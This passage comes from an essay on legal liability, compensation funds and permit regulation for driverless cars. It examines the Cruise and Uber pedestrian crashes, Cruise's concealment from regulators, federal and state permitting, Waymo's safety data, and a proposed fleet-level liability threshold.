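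Lawmakers could instead replace the lost claims with what ARI calls a "net", a fund that compensates victims regardless of who was at fault. Congress did this for childhood vaccines in 1986, after the flood of lawsuits against their makers. The fund's money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease it protects against. People with an injury that the scheme recognises can claim from the fund, and manufacturers are protected from most lawsuits. A similar fund for AI could compensate an injured pedestrian or the family of a murder victim. It would be harder to run for rejected job applicants, because many don't know that software scored them, whereas medical records show who received a vaccine and when.

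## What driverless-car regulation shows

Driverless cars are the best available test of whether lawsuits and permits protect bystanders. Their victims are often outside the car and can usually tell whose car it was, and the largest operators have enough money to pay. In some places, officials can also take a company's cars off the road within hours. Few other AI systems meet all these conditions, so if lawsuits and permits work for driverless cars, that wouldn't prove they work for hiring software. It would be more worrying if they failed for driverless cars, because the conditions for protecting people from other AI systems are mostly worse.

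### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her in front of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a majority-owned subsidiary of General Motors. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, Fortune (2024) reports, so the car tried to pull over with her trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet and injured her severely.

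Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response. In his notes on the firm's report, Dan Luu writes that the software could have moved the car up to 100 feet. The car stopped sooner because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, which the system classified as a faulty speed sensor.

An engineer told colleagues about the movement at 3:45 the next morning, and more than 100 employees soon knew about the dragging. Cruise had already issued a press statement that blamed the Nissan. At 6:45 am, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and its head of communications discussed whether to correct the statement or release the full video, and decided to do neither. Cruise staff then spent the day briefing officials.

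| Audience | What Cruise told or showed them on 3 October |
|---|---|
| The mayor's office | The full video, reportedly with connection problems, and nothing about the dragging |
| NHTSA | The same, then a working copy of the video that afternoon, with a written report that left out the dragging |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Highway Patrol | The full video, reportedly with connection problems, and nothing about the dragging |
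| The city's transport, police and fire departments | The full video without problems; officials noticed the dragging and asked about it |
| Journalists | The uncorrected statement |

The California DMV, which issues the state's driverless permits, learned about the dragging from another agency. It received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Its order said that Cruise's omission of the dragging had hindered it from judging promptly whether the cars were safe. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) adds that the department can act immediately against an unreasonable risk to the public, and that a suspension has no set length.

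Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country. Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise also made several payments:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides;
- $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports;
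- $500,000 to settle a criminal case in which it admitted giving federal investigators a false report;
- reportedly $8 million to $12 million to the injured woman.

Her settlement was therefore about four to six times all the government penalties combined, but every amount on this list is small compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had lost on Cruise. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. The suspension probably contributed to that decision, because it had shut Cruise out of its main market and set it back more than a year, but a profitable company might have survived it.

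#### Whether the threat produced care or concealment

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators in those meetings, and Cruise included this finding in its own account. The staff had planned to show the video without explaining it. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors. He concludes that Cruise misled the public and at some point did so intentionally. Cruise's later admission to prosecutors also makes at least one of its written reports harder to explain as an honest mistake.

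A permit that officials can withdraw gives a company a reason to avoid accidents, but also a reason to hide them. Suppose a suspension would cost the company 100, and an honest report would lead to one 30% of the time. Reporting honestly would then cost the company 30 on average. If officials suspend every company they catch hiding facts, hiding them costs less than reporting honestly as long as officials catch fewer than 30% of the companies that do it. Doubling the penalty for concealment would lower that threshold to 15%. Having cars send crash videos straight to the regulator would be better still, because the company would no longer choose what officials see.

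Concealing the dragging made little sense even on selfish grounds, because Cruise was very likely to get caught. Firefighters had freed the woman from under the car, and other officials had watched the video without interruption. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Smith notes that Cruise told NHTSA about the dragging in its 30-day report only after General Motors urged it to. General Motors sells millions of cars regulated by NHTSA, so it had much more to lose than Cruise by annoying the agency.

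There is less evidence that the threat made Cruise more careful. On the afternoon after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet, and Vogt and the chief operating officer said no. Cars that might have dragged another pedestrian stayed on the streets for three more weeks. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles on 2 November, nine days after the suspension. The permit system did protect pedestrians, but mostly because the suspension took the cars off the road, not because fear of it led Cruise to do so.

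### Uber and Elaine Herzberg

Five years earlier, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, which had much lighter rules. Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crossing, on the night of 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The software failed to predict her path because it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crossings. It had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, and added a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid reacting to false alarms.

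A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road but kept looking down, and records showed her phone was streaming a television programme. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

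The only person a court punished for the Uber crash was the employee supervising the car, who had not designed the software or decided to let one person supervise it alone. Investigators blamed her inattention for the crash, but they also criticised Uber's weak safety management. A driverless cab has no driver who could be blamed instead of the company. In *Benavides*, by comparison, the jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver.

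Arizona's governor banned Uber's tests, and Uber closed its programme there. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were each enough to shut down a driverless programme. This oversimplifies what happened at Uber, which resumed limited tests in Pennsylvania later in 2018 and sold the unit, which was losing a lot of money, in December 2020. By then Uber had changed its software and put two people in each test car. These changes may be evidence that a death and its aftermath can make a company more careful, although the lawsuit was only one of several pressures on Uber.

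### Who lets a robotaxi on the road

#### The federal system

Under the American system of self-certification, a carmaker whose design breaks a federal standard can ask for an exemption, usually by arguing that the car is at least as safe without the required feature. The main type of exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a cab with no steering wheel or pedals. It first certified the vehicle itself, and NHTSA investigated. Zoox later petitioned for permission and received it in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*).

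Tesla's Cybercab also lacks a steering wheel and pedals, but Tesla certified it without an exemption and put a few into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. Tesla insists that the rules on manual controls do not apply to the car (DaSilva, *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*, 2026). NHTSA opened an investigation into an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day. It says it will consider how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

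An exemption is better for bystanders than self-certification, because officials examine the company's argument first and can attach conditions. But the Cybercab dispute is mainly about parts such as pedals and mirrors. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that NHTSA has begun work on eight changes to its standards, on similar subjects such as brake pedals, wipers and lights. As with the proposed brake standard, how well the software drives is a separate question, left largely to the states.

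#### California and Britain

California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering the service to the public. A company must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages, and it needs the Public Utilities Commission's permission to charge for rides. Since July 2026, police have been able to send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before that, they couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. The notice carries no fine, but the company must forward it to the DMV, which can use it when deciding whether to restrict a permit.

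The people most exposed to the cars have little say in these decisions. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city asked the commission to require safety standards before allowing robotaxis to expand. The commission approved the expansion anyway, less than two months before the Cruise crash.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a national standard for the driving itself. Ministers must write safety principles that require self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a harder test than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. A company must take legal responsibility for how an authorised car drives, and operators need a licence to run cars with nobody in charge on board.

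The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false safety information or withhold information they need, which is the kind of failure that ended Cruise's service. The penalties increase if somebody dies or is seriously injured. Special inspectors can investigate crashes to learn from them without assigning blame, and victims can already claim compensation under Britain's 2018 insurance rule. On paper, Britain's system protects bystanders best of the three, but the government does not plan to have it fully in force until the second half of 2027, so nobody knows yet how well it works.

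### Whether Waymo's cars are safer for people outside them

Waymo publishes a comparison between its cars and human drivers in the same cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table shows crashes in which anyone was injured, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes with injuries involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
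| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Injury crashes of all kinds fell by 82%, so pedestrians seem to have gained more than other people. This does not show that Waymo takes more care to protect pedestrians, because nearly half of its remaining injury crashes were rear-end collisions, and better software can prevent only some of the crashes in which a human driver hits a Waymo from behind.

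Waymo's staff calculated these figures, but they used crash reports that the company must file with NHTSA, and they publish the data so that others can check it. Waymo raises the figures for human drivers because, by a national estimate, people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reductions would still be about 89% for pedestrians and 80% for cyclists.

The other important adjustment is for location. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more pedestrians. This is sensible, but an independent study shows that it has a large effect on the results.

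#### The independent study

Teoh and colleagues, who work for the insurer-funded IIHS, read 736 reports of driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers in the same urban areas.

The study provides little evidence about people outside the car. Waymo had one of these crashes with a pedestrian, a rate 76% below the human one, and three with cyclists, a rate 19% above it. With so few cases, the true cyclist rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to almost four times as high. The pedestrian result could also be due to chance.

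The human drivers in the IIHS study hit pedestrians about 0.08 times per million miles, while Waymo's comparison implies a rate of 0.34 for human drivers. At the lower IIHS rates, human drivers would have had roughly 23 crashes with pedestrians and 14 with cyclists over Waymo's 271 million miles, compared with Waymo's 7 and 9. This comparison is crude because the IIHS rates cover whole urban areas, including suburbs where few people walk. But it suggests that Waymo's cars hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers would under either method, while the benefit to cyclists depends heavily on the choice of comparison.

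Many driverless cars carry no passengers, so fewer people can be hurt and their crashes look less severe. Jang (2026) estimated in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that this explained about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human-driven crashes. Counts of injured pedestrians largely avoid this problem because they don't depend on how many people are in the car.

A subtler weakness is that the companies write the crash reports. Jang had an AI model read their descriptions and identify which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of these correctly. Jang thinks the companies' framing influenced the model's answers. Researchers who rely on the descriptions could make the same mistake.

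All this evidence concerns one company, Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. A company with a worse record can withhold its mileage, so the published results probably make the industry look safer than it is.

#### Insurance claims

The insurer Swiss Re has worked with Waymo on studies that compare damages claims instead of crashes. The larger one, by Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues from both companies, covers 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo faced nine claims for property damage, 88% fewer than the 78 or so that human drivers would have faced, and two for injury, 92% fewer than about 26. The researchers based the human figures on more than 500,000 claims, adjusted for where the vehicles were. The reductions were almost as large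 when they compared Waymo only with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment.

Liability claims are a better indication of responsibility than crash counts, because people usually claim against the party they blame. However, most damage claims come from other motorists, and the study doesn't report pedestrians separately. Both injury claims were still open, more could have arrived later, and some victims never claim. Waymo's involvement in the study is also a reason for caution, although Swiss Re would lose money if it routinely underestimated risks.

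### Harms that injury counts miss

San Francisco's fire department recorded more than 50 cases in 2023 of driverless cars obstructing emergency crews. A car that blocks a fire engine without hitting anyone doesn't appear in the injury figures, even if somebody dies in the fire. The family would struggle to prove that a few minutes' delay caused the death. In December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic lights in the city, and stalled Waymo cars blocked junctions. California now requires companies to direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of an emergency order.

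In autumn 2025, Austin's school district recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children. None of the children was hurt, so they had no claim for damages. NHTSA investigated, and Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars. The district said some violations happened after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them. A regulator could act on these near misses before a car hit a child, when lawsuits could do almost nothing.

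More driving can also cancel out some of the benefit of safer driving. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in the city tripled as its fleet grew, even though its crash rate per mile fell. Robotaxis make the streets safer when they replace human driving, but they also add miles if low fares draw people off buses or if the cars circle while they wait for riders. On Waymo's own figures, its cars would have to drive about 13 miles for every human mile they replaced before they injured more pedestrians than human drivers would have. On the IIHS figure for all crashes, the total would start to rise at about three miles. Neither seems likely at present, so extra traffic should reduce the benefit without reversing it.

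### What deserves the credit

None of these studies tests whether liability or permits made Waymo safer. They compare its software with human drivers, who sometimes drink or look at their phones, so some improvement would have been likely under almost any law, provided the technology worked. Waymo also has commercial reasons to protect pedestrians. The same sensors protect its riders, and a widely shared video of a crash can damage a company whose product is safe driving.

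Cruise faced the same permit system and injury law as Waymo in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes by Cruise's driverless cars that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles when it hit the woman. If nearly all of those miles were driverless, it had up to eight such crashes per million miles, compared with about 1.6 for Waymo in San Francisco and 2.4 for human drivers there. This rough calculation suggests that the two companies took very different levels of care under the same legal threats. Their managers, engineering and schedules must explain much of the difference.

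Comparing states doesn't reveal a clear effect of permits either. California is stricter than Arizona, Texas and Georgia, where Waymo also operates. Waymo reports injury crash rates 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles, compared with 71% in Phoenix, 84% in Austin and 87% in Atlanta. But Waymo uses much the same driving system everywhere. If it designs that system to satisfy California, pedestrians in Phoenix also benefit from California's rules, and comparing the cities would miss that benefit.

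The theory of liability fits Waymo well, but it fails to predict what Cruise did in a similar situation. Waymo owns and runs its cars, so it can't blame a customer at the wheel. The cars record their crashes, and Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, is one of the richest in the world. Waymo's effective liability is therefore probably close to the full harm, and in Shavell's model a firm in that position takes care. The theory fits Cruise's situation almost as well, because Cruise also ran its own cars, had cameras on them and belonged to a rich parent.

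Permits more clearly deserve some credit, because regulators used them to remove a dangerous operator. Pedestrians in San Francisco were safer in November 2023 than if Cruise had kept running the same software. Cruise's example may also have made its competitors more open with regulators, but they would have had reasons to learn from its collapse anyway. Better evidence could come from places that change their rules while companies are already operating there, if those companies have to publish their mileage.

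### Should a safe fleet escape liability?

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues that courts should judge a driverless car by the record of its whole fleet. Because all the cars share what they learn, the fleet's crash rate is better evidence about the design than any single crash. According to NYU Law's *Rules of the Road*, his proposal may let a manufacturer avoid liability if data shows that its fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional cars. The manufacturer would still be liable for malfunctions, and probably strictly liable if a hacker took control.

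Geistfeld favors a clear threshold because fear of lawsuits could delay cars that would save many lives. Geistfeld writes in NYU's *Why the Next Person Hit by a Driverless Car* (2018) that driverless cars will kill some people before they reach their full potential, and that the law must allow this to some degree, ideally within limits. A clear threshold would also spare juries from evaluating software line by line.

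For a pedestrian, the main danger is in the average. Suppose that, over the same distance, human drivers and a driverless fleet cause these injuries:

| | People in vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Driverless fleet | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Under Geistfeld's threshold, the maker of a fleet that is twice as safe as human drivers overall would escape design liability, even if the fleet injures more people outside vehicles than human drivers do. In the IIHS results, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers by the end of 2024, which easily meets the threshold, but their estimated rate of crashes with cyclists was slightly higher than human drivers'. That estimate was too uncertain to show whether cyclists were worse off, so it doesn't justify taking away their right to sue. A fairer rule would require a fleet to meet the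 threshold separately for people outside the car.

Proving this for deaths would take a long time. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet that had killed nobody would need to drive about 500 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was less than half the national rate. Showing the same for pedestrian deaths alone would take nearly three billion miles. The software would change many times over that distance, so the early miles might be weak evidence of how safe the current version is.

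Even a fleet that passes a safety test for pedestrians could leave some of them worse off. Suppose human drivers injure 20 pedestrians, 10 of whom receive compensation. If a fleet injures 10 but none of them can sue, 10 people go without compensation in either case. The 10 who avoid injury are much better off, but anyone the fleet hits loses the claim she would have had against a careless human driver. She could still sue over a malfunction, but it isn't always clear what counts as one. Cruise, for example, could have argued that its car pulled over after a crash exactly as its engineers had intended.

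The immunity would also weaken companies' incentive to make their cars safer. Suppose a fleet is already three times as safe as human drivers, and a cheap software change would prevent a tenth of its remaining crashes with pedestrians. If the company isn't liable for the design, it has no legal reason to make the change. If NHTSA adopted the threshold as a federal standard, pre-emption could extend the same problem to every state.

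A company as safe as Waymo appears to be doesn't need this protection. Its cars had 24 injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists over 271 million miles. Paying an average of $1 million for each, even when Waymo wasn't to blame, would cost it about nine cents a mile. That is a small part of a cab fare, but $1 million could decide whether an injured pedestrian can afford years of care.
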